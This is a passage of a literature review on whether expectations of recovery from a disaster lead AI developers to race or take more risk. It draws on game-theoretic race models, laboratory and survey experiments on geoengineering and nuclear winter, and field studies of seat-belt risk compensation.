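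The danger also depends on what teams know about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that it is lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, not even their own. Jensen and colleagues report that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's 2022 work on information in races instead found that revealing capabilities publicly reduces the danger, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. A milder disaster could push a race towards that exception if it makes losing relatively worse, as it does in the models with e.

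### When the size of the disaster cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about severity. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it proves safe, D the cost of a disaster to each player and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

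- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the player that deploys first
- −(1 − π)D for the other player

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. A player would rather lead than follow whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

Suppose I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100. Each player wants to deploy first once V exceeds 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". If better prospects of recovery cut D to 50, the top of the region falls to 25, but the players still deploy once V exceeds 12.5. The damage halves and the chance of disaster stays the same, so the offset is zero. Tan stresses that a larger D widens the suicide region. It does so by giving more deployments a negative expected value, without making the players deploy any earlier.

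The size of the disaster cancels out only when the players compare just two options, deploying first and letting the rival deploy first. It matters again when neither player deploying is also an option, because that outcome avoids the disaster. Tan contrasts this result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players choose whether to start racing, and mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan also accepts that reliable monitoring can restore caution, because a leader who knows that its rival is years away from AGI can compare deploying with waiting instead of with losing the race.

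Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that firms may race to AGI even when they expect it to leave them worse off. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI until the market passes a critical size, after which they expect to be worse off but still race. Since the expected loss doesn't stop firms in these larger markets from racing, reducing it may do little to make them less cautious.

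### When rivals can slow down together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would pace AI development without government intervention. In its model, each firm can watch its rival and respond. The paper appeared in September 2026, the same month Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing.

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at a speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face the same hazard rate, which may grow as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

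Until then, a firm's profits grow at a proportional rate α per unit of capability it adds and shrink at a rate β per unit its rival adds. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow at a rate α − β per unit when they advance together. Firms that pace stay exactly on the threshold, advancing at speed g and taking no risk, while firms that race advance at speed 1.

Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g, so it makes profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). In return, the firms accept a hazard that reduces their expected future profits. If the hazard is constant, it works like an addition to the discount rate, the rate at which firms mark down future profits. Pacing forever is therefore at least as good as racing forever when

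hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the growing hazard.

Below this cutoff, pacing cannot last forever. A firm that breaks away from the threshold and races forever stays at least level with its rival. Whatever the rival does, the firm earns at least as much as it would in a joint race, which is more than it earns by pacing.

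Endless racing stops being an equilibrium when the effective hazard is above a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. Suppose the leading firm expects its rival to race whatever happens. If the leader slows down, it gives up growth worth α for each unit of capability without gaining β, because the rival keeps racing. The leader therefore prefers racing unless the hazard is above the cutoff, in which case it gains by staying on the threshold for a while, even though its rival catches up.

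Between the two cutoffs, either racing or pacing can sustain itself. In one numerical example, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profits if it races immediately, and 0.3396 if it slows until its rival catches up and both then race. A leader that expects a race therefore joins it, even though two firms tied at the threshold would both do better by pacing.

### What recovery does to pacing

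Fudenberg and Koh consider only disasters that end all profits, but their condition extends to milder ones. Suppose that each disaster permanently destroys a share of both firms' profits and the race then continues. Disasters that halve future profits and occur at a hazard of 0.08 a year reduce expected profits at the same rate as disasters that end all profits and occur at a hazard of 0.04 a year.

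Let g = 0.5, α = 0.14 and β = 0.04. The lower cutoff is then g(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, and the higher cutoff is gα = 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07. The hazard above the safety threshold is 0.08 a year, and the firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year. The table gives the value of each course of action as a multiple of current annual profits.

| Share of future profits lost in each disaster | Hazard acts like | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Which can be an equilibrium? |
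|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.08 | 7.7 | 10 | Pacing only |
| 75% | 0.06 | 9.1 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 50% | 0.04 | 11.1 | 10 | Racing only |

Pacing stops being an equilibrium once the firms expect to lose less than 62.5 percent of their profits in a disaster. Firms that expect to lose everything can both pace and face no risk. If both come to expect to lose half, they race, and the chance of at least one disaster within ten years is 55 percent. The firms expect to be better off, since racing is now worth 11.1 years of profits. The public may be much worse off, because it faced no expected loss when the firms were pacing.

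The firms change how fast they race only at the cutoffs. If they come to expect to lose a quarter of their profits in a disaster instead of half, they are already racing at full speed and can't go faster, so the full benefit of the milder disaster remains.

Faster safety research can compensate for a stronger belief in recovery. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the lower cutoff falls to 0.025, and pacing is possible again even when a disaster destroys only half of profits. But firms that start too far above the threshold may keep racing, because they would lose too much growth while waiting for safety to catch up and would still be exposed to the hazard.

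Secrecy is a greater obstacle to pacing when disasters are milder. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms whose new systems stay hidden for some time before release, which lets a firm race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With the figures above, firms can sustain pacing when systems stay hidden for up to about 6.6 years if a disaster destroys 75 percent of profits, but for only about one year if it destroys 65 percent. An outside evaluator who reports on unreleased systems would shorten the time they stay hidden.

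Pausing is reversible in this model, but in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, a firm that stops can't start again. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms can't observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each keeps going while it waits for the other to stop.

In these models, a firm's risk-taking depends on how much of its profits it expects to recover, which may have little to do with humanity's recovery. If an AI disaster killed a million people, for example, voters might shut the industry down. The firms would not recover even though civilization would, so the risk of such a disaster would deter them as much as if no recovery were possible. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they also took some of society's losses into account.

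### How much of the rush fear could prevent

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the motives for racing. In the model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what every lab stands to gain.

Gan measures how much a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, the total over the whole period, before a lab will accept it. If a rule made all the labs slow down together, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough, reflecting only their preference for earlier profits. A racing lab requires 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the hazard it creates because the other two labs bear the rest, which adds 0.5 points, and the contest for the prize adds another 7.5.

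In the main scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. Removing the contest while each lab still ignores the harm to the others lowers the chance to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between the two outcomes. If each lab first starts counting the whole hazard that its own research creates, removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent of that gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. It falls to 44 percent when Gan assumes that racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

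These figures illustrate how the motives interact and are not estimates of real behaviour. Gan takes the 75 percent from a published scenario and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. The result also covers only the probability of catastrophe, not its severity, because every catastrophe in the model is total.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the effect of a milder catastrophe. If a catastrophe would destroy only half of what the labs stand to gain, each month of delay protects at most half as much, so a lab would need at least twice the reduction in hazard to accept the delay. Racing labs would spend as much as they can on research, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 81 percent. Their expected loss would still fall from 75 to about 41 percent of their gains, with the added risk offsetting roughly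 9 percent of the benefit of the milder catastrophe.

Under the common rule, the labs have much more room to speed up. The chance of catastrophe would rise from 6 percent but stay below 12 percent. If it rose to 9 percent, the offset would be about 55 percent. Belief in recovery could therefore undo more of the benefit among labs that have agreed to slow down than among labs that are already racing.

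The labs in Gan's model also partly offset improvements in safety research by speeding up. When safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 percent. It would fall to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace. Across the improvements Gan tests, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

### When one side expects to recover better

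Most of these models assume that a disaster harms every racer equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues make this assumption by giving every team a payoff of 0 if a disaster occurs. But one country may have more farmland, better shelters or fewer enemies than another, and one company's leaders may have a refuge that their competitors lack.

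The difference matters in the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which everyone knows everyone's capabilities. The most capable team wins, and it chooses the highest safety level that still gives the runner-up no reason to cut corners and overtake it. That level equals the winning team's lead divided by the runner-up's e. If the lead is 0.2 and the runner-up's e is 0.25, the leader's safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the runner-up comes to believe that a disaster would be half as bad for it, its e doubles, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent. The leader's own expectation of recovery has no effect, so even a leader that fears total ruin takes the extra risk.

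One confident firm can also end pacing. Suppose one of the firms in the table expects a disaster to destroy all of its profits, while the other expects to lose only half. The second firm gains by racing. The first can then no longer keep the more advanced firm near the safety threshold by slowing down, so it races too. For the first firm, racing is worth 7.7 years of profits, compared with 10 for pacing. An agreement to pace therefore depends on the firm least afraid of a disaster, and persuading the most worried firm to worry more would not help.

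One cautious lab can only partly compensate for the others. When one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace of the common rule by itself, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves.

In Tan's model, unequal recovery does not by itself change either player's choice between leading and following. Tan leaves this case to future work, but D still cancels out for each player separately. A player that will suffer its own D either way can ignore it when choosing, even if its rival's D is ten times as large.

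This changes if a player thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. Deploying first then seems to protect everyone, and that protection is worth more when a disaster would be worse. Suppose I is 10 and a player believes its system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 60 percent. If D is 25, the player wants to deploy first once V exceeds 6.25. If D falls to 10, V must exceed 10. Belief in recovery makes this player more willing to wait, because it has less to fear from letting the rival go first.

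A more severe loss again discourages risk-taking when it falls on whoever took the risk. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a disaster takes away the gains only of players who skipped safety precautions. Tan considers a penalty for deploying a system without a safety certificate, though the formula applies it only if the system turns out to be unsafe. With I = 10 and π = 0.8, a penalty of 50 raises the value at which a player deploys from 12.5 to 25. If the player expects to recover half of the penalty, that value falls to 18.75. A developer that ignores the prospect of a shared disaster may still respond to a loss that its rivals would escape.

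## Experiments that vary the danger or the expected damage

The models of lone and racing developers assume that people weigh a disaster by how likely it is and how much they would lose. Experimenters can test this assumption by giving randomly chosen groups different odds, losses or information and comparing what the groups do. The experiments closest to the question of recovery cover a laboratory version of the AI race, attitudes to nuclear retaliation, and cooperation against climate change.

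### A laboratory AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online participants played rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had moved further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

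A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Participants did not choose Safe more often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, contrary to the prediction the researchers registered before collecting data. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average share of Unsafe choices was 55.8 percent at the 60 percent maximum and 56.4 percent at the 90 percent maximum. Participants' general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their choices between Safe and Unsafe either.

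The share was higher at the 10 percent maximum, at 64.0 percent, and simple comparisons with the other two groups were statistically significant. However, the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 percent of the group with the 60 percent maximum and 43 percent of the group with the 90 percent maximum. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and the pairing of participants.

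The rules of the game may explain part of this weak response. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, which is its expected length, and the rival always chooses Unsafe. A player who does the same ties and can expect 61 points when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 when it is 60 percent and 7 when it is 90 percent. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe eight times loses by half a step and earns 16.6 points with no risk of a setback, because losers never suffer one. At the 90 percent maximum, a player can therefore expect more points from losing narrowly than from tying, while still choosing Unsafe in almost every round. Real AI companies could not avoid the risk by finishing second if a disaster would hurt the second-place company as well.

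In an unplanned analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and had an average lead, a rival's Unsafe move almost doubled the odds of an Unsafe reply (regression coefficient 0.640, p = 0.001). In the preregistered model, which lets each pair have its own baseline, the coefficient is 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both players tended to choose Unsafe from the start.

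The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.238 (p = 0.113), or by 0.296 (p = 0.048) if the regression also includes the player's choice in the first round. But when both had just chosen Unsafe, the player in front was more likely to choose Unsafe again (the coefficients add up to about +0.25). The regressions support the paper's title only in part. The researchers caution that these are associations, because each choice depends on everything both players did earlier in the race.

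This experiment varied the chance of a setback, but not whether a player could recover from one. A maximum risk of 60 percent with everything at stake is equivalent to a maximum risk of 90 percent with two-thirds of earnings at stake only if players care about average earnings alone. If so, the lack of any difference between the 60 and 90 percent conditions suggests that letting players keep a third of their earnings after a setback would not have made them more reckless. But people often treat the chance of a loss and its size differently, so this is only indirect evidence about recovery.

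### Learning that a nuclear war would be worse

In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Paul Ingram (2023) changed how much damage people expected from a nuclear war. He surveyed 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. Half of the participants in each country first spent a minute looking at two infographics about nuclear winter, the worldwide cooling and famine that smoke from burning cities could cause. The infographics drew on a 2022 study which found that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people.

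All participants then read fictional news stories in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons in Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. They rated several possible responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

| Country | Support for a nuclear strike after seeing the infographics | Support without seeing them | Difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 3.6 points | 1.8 |
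| United Kingdom | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 2.9 points | 1.4 |
| Both | 266 of 1,500 (17.7%) | 315 of 1,500 (21.0%) | 3.3 points | 2.3 |

The last column divides each difference by its standard error. Ingram describes all of his key findings as significant at the 95 percent level, which requires a z of about 1.96. Neither country reaches that level alone, although the two together do. (In one place his text gives each country the other's counts, but the national totals show which are right.)

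Supporters of the governing parties changed most. Among American Democrats, 66 people in the group that saw the infographics favoured a strike, compared with 96 in the group that didn't. Among all other Americans the numbers were 65 and 62, so the whole American difference came from Democrats. It is unclear why they would respond to the information when other Americans did not.

The result is consistent with the recovery hypothesis, since people who become less willing to risk a war when they expect it to be worse may become more willing when they expect it to be milder. But the response was small for such a large change in the expected death toll, perhaps partly because about four in five people already declined to support a strike, which left little support to lose.

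The infographics may also have turned some participants against retaliation by making them picture nuclear deaths, whether or not they learned anything about the climate. The infographics showed direct deaths as well as famine, and only the people who saw them had to estimate how many people would die from blast, radiation and starvation. A third group that saw only the direct deaths would have separated these explanations.

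### Does knowing about a fallback weaken prevention?

Climate researchers have run many more experiments on whether learning about solar geoengineering weakens support for cutting emissions. If it does, learning about AI resilience might make people care less about AI safety.

*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,284 Americans made real choices. Everyone read three short texts on contested topics, which hid the purpose of the study. One group's texts included one on climate change and geoengineering. Of the two comparison groups, one read about climate change and ordinary ways to cut emissions, and the other read nothing about the climate. Participants could then donate up to 30 pence they had earned in a quiz to a climate charity or to one of two other charities. They could also click on links to real petitions.

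Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect on whether people gave to the climate charity or clicked on the climate petition, on their support for a carbon tax, or on their plans to reduce their own emissions. Among those who read about geoengineering, 15.4 percent gave to the charity, compared with 14.3 percent of those who read about cutting emissions and 14.8 percent of those who read nothing about the climate. For petition clicks, the figures were 15.3, 16.2 and 15.8 percent, in the same order.

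Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested whether any effect was small enough to ignore, and concluded that it was. But their results are still consistent with a modest effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for donations runs from a fall of about 2.7 percentage points, which would mean nearly a fifth fewer donors, to a rise of about 3.9 points.

The gap was larger in people's plans to reduce their emissions. On a five-point scale, those who read about geoengineering averaged 3.25 and those who read about ordinary emissions cuts averaged 3.45, a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. However, people who read nothing about the climate averaged 3.29, so reading about geoengineering seems to have discouraged hardly anyone, while reading about emissions cuts may have encouraged people. If the same holds for AI, talking about resilience could do harm by drawing attention away from prevention,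 even if it reassures nobody. This is one comparison among several, though, and the donations show no such pattern.

Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, surveyed 2,509 Americans and measured their beliefs and policy preferences. Participants read a balanced account of spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, a message about cutting emissions, both, or neither. None of the messages significantly changed average support for eight climate policies, though all the estimated effects were slightly positive.

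The account of geoengineering did change what people believed, but in the opposite direction from what critics fear. Participants who read it became 0.14 standard deviations less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emissions cuts. They also became about 0.20 standard deviations more worried that delay would force the world to use unproven and harmful technologies.

The lack of an effect on policy is less reassuring for AI because these participants learned about a fallback but didn't come to trust it. The experiment therefore couldn't show what believing in a recovery would do. Antoan and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Raimi and colleagues that used a much rosier account, suggesting that people would not have to do much more about climate change. Americans who read it became less supportive of cutting emissions, while those who read a more moderate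 account did not. An AI executive who is sure that humanity would recover has more in common with readers of the rosy account.

Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, tested the question on Facebook instead of in a survey. In three experiments, they showed advertisements for a large American environmental group to about 340,000 users. In the first, 171,607 users saw an advertisement and 1.9 percent "liked" the group's page. In the largest audience, 1.61 percent of users liked the page when the advertisements presented geoengineering as part of a "rational" climate policy, compared with 1.76 percent for matching advertisements about clean technology. When the advertisements called the policy "sensible", the figures were 1.51 and 1.68 percent. They found little or no effect in either direction, except with extreme messages.

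Likes are hard to interpret here. When the advertisement presented geoengineering as sensible, Merk and Wagner took extra likes as a sign that it was displacing interest in emissions cuts. They took extra likes as a sign of greater interest in cutting emissions when the advertisement attacked geoengineering as an oil-industry excuse. But someone who had decided that emissions no longer mattered might ignore both advertisements, and counting likes on the first would miss that person's indifference.

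Some experiments have found the reverse of moral hazard. Merk and Wagner cite a 2016 study of about 650 people by Merk and colleagues, in which Germans who learned about geoengineering became more willing to pay for carbon offsets, possibly because the technology frightened them. Cherry and colleagues (2021) found that information about geoengineering raised support for a carbon tax among Americans with egalitarian and communitarian values.

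### Games in which a group faces a shared loss

Unlike survey participants, players in laboratory games can lose their own money if they judge a disaster badly. *Climate Games*, by Andrews, Delton and Kline, describes a common version in which each player starts with some money and decides how much to pay into a shared fund. Players keep whatever they have left if the fund reaches a target, and lose it all if the fund falls short.

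Hasson, Löfgren and Visser varied how bad the disaster was in *Climate Change in a Public Goods Game* (2009). Students at the University of Cape Town played once, in groups of four, and imagined they were setting a country's climate policy. Each started with 100 rand and had to spend a separate budget on either mitigation or adaptation. Mitigation made a disaster less likely for the whole group, while adaptation reduced only the player's own loss. Disaster was certain if nobody mitigated, and its chance fell to 30 percent if everybody did.

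In the milder version, a disaster left players with 58 rand if they had adapted and 20 if they had mitigated. In the more severe version, it left them with 40 rand if they had adapted and a debt of 20 if they had mitigated, which was taken out of their attendance fee. Only about a quarter of people mitigated overall, and the severity of the disaster made no significant difference to how many did.

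This may be because the worse disaster raised both the gain from adapting and the gain from cooperating by about half, so players had no clear reason to change their behaviour. If one other player mitigated, adapting earned a player 17 rand more than mitigating in the milder version and 26 rand more in the severe one. But if all four players mitigated instead of adapting, each earned 18 rand more in the milder version and 27 rand more in the severe one. For a similar reason, the size of a shared disaster does not affect the results of Tan's racing model.

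*Climate Change Disaster Management* describes a closely related student experiment. Its abstract reports little mitigation, whether the disaster was certain or uncertain, and again no significant difference between larger and smaller disasters.

Players do seem to take less care when they would lose less than others. In *To mitigate or to adapt?*, Blanco, Dutcher and Haller put people who faced different potential losses in the same group. Those who stood to lose less invested less in preventing the loss. This fits the prediction that the developer who expects to recover best will take the least care, even if it knows that others would suffer more.

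An experiment at the University of Innsbruck is closer still to private recoverability. Participants played in groups of four, and each had 10 tokens and faced a loss of 20. Each token a player spent on prevention lowered the chance of the loss by 2.5 percentage points for the whole group. In one version, players could also buy private protection, which reduced their own loss by 1.5 tokens for each token spent.

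Prevention is worth less to people who have bought private protection. A token of prevention saves an unprotected player 0.5 tokens on average, but only 0.31 once that player has spent five tokens on protection. In the first round, participants spent an average of 6.69 tokens on prevention when it was the only option and 5.44 when they could also protect themselves, a drop of about 19 percent. Each version had only 48 participants. Some of the drop may have occurred because prevention and protection had to be bought from the same 10 tokens, which would reduce spending on prevention even if protection made nobody feel safer.

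In *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023), a fallback had the opposite effect. Players facing a shared loss could protect themselves with a risky technology, and the threat of its use could make them cooperate more on prevention. A likely explanation is that players wanted to avoid needing the technology, whereas nobody has reason to fear private protection that works.

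Plans for recovering from an AI disaster differ in the same way. An executive's stocked shelter resembles the private protection in Innsbruck and might reduce the executive's interest in prevention. A plan to regain control by cutting off a country's electricity is more like the risky technology. Officials who understood what the plan would involve might try harder to avoid ever needing it.

None of these games compared recoverable losses with permanent ones. Hasson and colleagues had everyone play only once because climate decisions are largely irreversible, but they did this in both versions of their game.

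### From paid participants to executives and heads of government

The sums in these experiments were small. The winner of the AI race earned £2, and Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's participants had at most 30 pence to give away. This may matter less than it seems. Hasson and colleagues cite an experiment in which the size of the stakes did not significantly affect how much people contributed to their group. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite similar evidence about donations, except that people stopped giving everything away when the stakes were extremely high.

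A more basic limit is that participants can recover from any loss in a laboratory. Those who lose all their points go home with their health, savings and families intact. Experimenters can vary the size of a loss, but they cannot ethically expose anyone to ruin, so they can only ask people to imagine a catastrophe from which nobody would recover. People may respond very differently to a danger that threatens their own lives.

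The executives who decide how fast to build AI also differ from survey participants. They have far more to gain from going ahead, and many have spent years thinking about the risks, so a one-minute infographic would probably not change their expectations much. In a 2019 survey, Merk and colleagues found moral hazard over geoengineering among lay people but not among experts. That suggests knowledge could protect against the effect, although those experts may have had no financial stake in the answer.

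Survey results carry over better to governments that listen to voters. If learning about a fallback made the public relax, politicians would face less pressure to regulate. The geoengineering experiments test this fairly directly and mostly find that balanced information does not make people relax. They are less useful for predicting what lobbyists would do. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* calls crowding out "clearly real" and argues that vested interests will use geoengineering as one more reason to do too little about emissions. Similarly, an AI company could cite a government's recovery plans to argue against a delay, even if the plans had not reassured its own staff or the public.

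Such an effect would be hard to detect outside the laboratory. SRM360's *Facts and Myths*, a guide to solar geoengineering, points out that even in retrospect nobody could be sure how the technology had affected emissions, because there would be no world without it to compare. Random assignment solves this problem by creating a comparison group, so small experiments are still worth running even though the question is about very large disasters.

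Leaders must also predict how other people will respond to protection, and they may be wrong. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) describes a game in which one player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, while the others, the citizens, could contribute to prevention. Citizens contributed even when the policymaker used geoengineering, but policymakers expected them to contribute less and so did not use it, which left everyone worse off. Similarly, a government that wrongly expected AI companies to speed up in response to a hardened power grid might leave the grid exposed without making the companies any more careful.

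## Field studies of people and firms who expect protection or rescue

Field studies measure decisions with higher stakes than those in laboratory games. Drivers who trust their airbags too much can die, and banks that count on a rescue can fail. However, the people and firms studied often choose their own protection, and other things change at the same time, so it is harder to tell what caused what.

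### Measuring an offset on the road

Traffic researchers compare the actual change in safety with the change engineers would expect if road users behaved exactly as before. A chapter published by Science Serving Society gives the example of a redesigned guardrail that should cut a driver's chance of dying on impact by 10 percent. If the actual reduction is 6 percent, the offset, or the share of the expected reduction that did not occur, is 40 percent. Any error in the engineers' estimate also makes the offset wrong.

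Some studies also split the death toll into two parts:

deaths = accidents × deaths per accident

Seat belts directly reduce deaths per accident, but they can change the number of accidents only by changing how people drive. Suppose belts cut deaths per accident by 40 percent and accidents rise by 10 percent. Deaths then fall by 34 percent (1.1 × 0.6 = 0.66) instead of 40 percent, so the extra accidents cancel 15 percent of the benefit. Accidents would have to rise by 67 percent to cancel all of it.

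In 1991, Asch and colleagues applied this split to New Jersey's seat belt law. Cohen and Einav report in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* that after the law passed, deaths per accident fell but the number of accidents rose significantly. Because the study covered only one state and one law, anything else that changed on New Jersey's roads at the time could have produced the same pattern. Accident counts are also unreliable, because many minor crashes are never reported to the police.

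### From Peltzman to the seat belt laws

Sam Peltzman's 1975 study examined the first American car-safety standards. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the required features as seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens and dual braking systems. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices. Peltzman estimated the death rate without the rules, compared it with the actual rate and found no benefit. He concluded that drivers had offset almost all of the expected reduction in deaths. The rules saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased.

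Peltzman's result depends heavily on the estimated death rate without the rules. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his equations and found them too unstable to support predictions. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but the engineering benefits were much larger. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work". He said his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response.

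Cohen and Einav had a better test because American states adopted seat belt laws at different times. They studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997 and looked separately at deaths among people outside cars, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Belts don't protect these people, so if more of them die when belt use rises, drivers have probably become less careful.

In a simple comparison, Cohen and Einav found that more people outside cars died where seat belt use was higher. The relationship reversed once they allowed for lasting differences between states. But people may buckle up because their roads are dangerous, so Cohen and Einav then isolated the changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws. Those changes had no significant effect on deaths outside cars.

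Their estimates also limit how much harm belt use could do to people outside cars. A 10 percent increase in belt use lowers deaths among car occupants by about 1.3 percent, or roughly 450 of the 35,000 a year at the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for deaths outside cars runs from a fall of 2.8 percent to a rise of 2.0 percent. Even a 2.0 percent rise would mean only about 100 more deaths among the 5,000 a year outside cars, about a fifth of the number of lives saved inside them.

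Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, 46 to 73 percent fewer than the 5,536 the federal government expected. They attribute the gap to the government's method, which used belt use among people in fatal crashes instead of belt use observed on the road. If riskier driving explained the gap instead, the offset would be much larger.

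*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced the main results and extended the data to 2019. It found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent, with no clear rise in deaths outside cars. But in three of four analyses that gave more weight to populous states, deaths outside cars rose after states strengthened an existing law. By contrast, *Risk compensation or risk reduction* (2007) found that belt laws made people outside cars safer too.

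### Drivers who choose their own airbags

State averages could hide a change in behavior among the drivers who gain the protection. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) therefore followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when airbags and antilock brakes were still optional. Over that period, 271 of them switched to a car with an airbag.

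Cautious drivers were more likely to buy the devices, which could make airbags look more effective than they are. Winston and colleagues corrected for this by using factors that should affect what people buy but not how they drive, such as insurance discounts for airbags. Neither device had a significant effect on accidents or injuries, and the researchers concluded that drivers had responded to the extra safety by driving faster.

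The data are too limited to support that conclusion. Only 16 accidents in the original sample caused evident injury or worse. The best estimate is that airbags cut the chance of such an accident by about 20 percent, but the standard error is 25 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 69 percent fall to a 29 percent rise. Winston and colleagues compare their estimate with an engineering forecast of up to 40 percent, which implies an offset of about half. But they also report separate engineering forecasts of 20 percent for injuries and 40 percent for deaths, and the offset is zero when their estimate is compared with the injury forecast.

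Winston and colleagues also point out that an offset has some benefit, since drivers who give up some safety reach their destinations sooner. The company in Trammell's model similarly gained from taking more risk.

### Racing drivers

Stock-car races lack many of the complications of ordinary roads. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) notes that the cars are similar, the drivers are all highly skilled, races usually stop for rain and every driver must wear a safety harness. Racing drivers also have much more to gain from taking a chance than ordinary drivers do, because squeezing through a narrow gap can win a place.

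Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied how drivers in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, responded as their cars became safer. Building Speed reports that a 10 percent improvement in safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving, and that five drivers with long careers also had more accidents as their cars improved. If the chance of injury in an accident falls by 10 percent and accidents rise by 2 percent, injuries fall by 8.2 percent, so the extra accidents offset about 18 percent of the safety gain. This offset is easier to detect than in the seat belt studies, but most of the gain remains.

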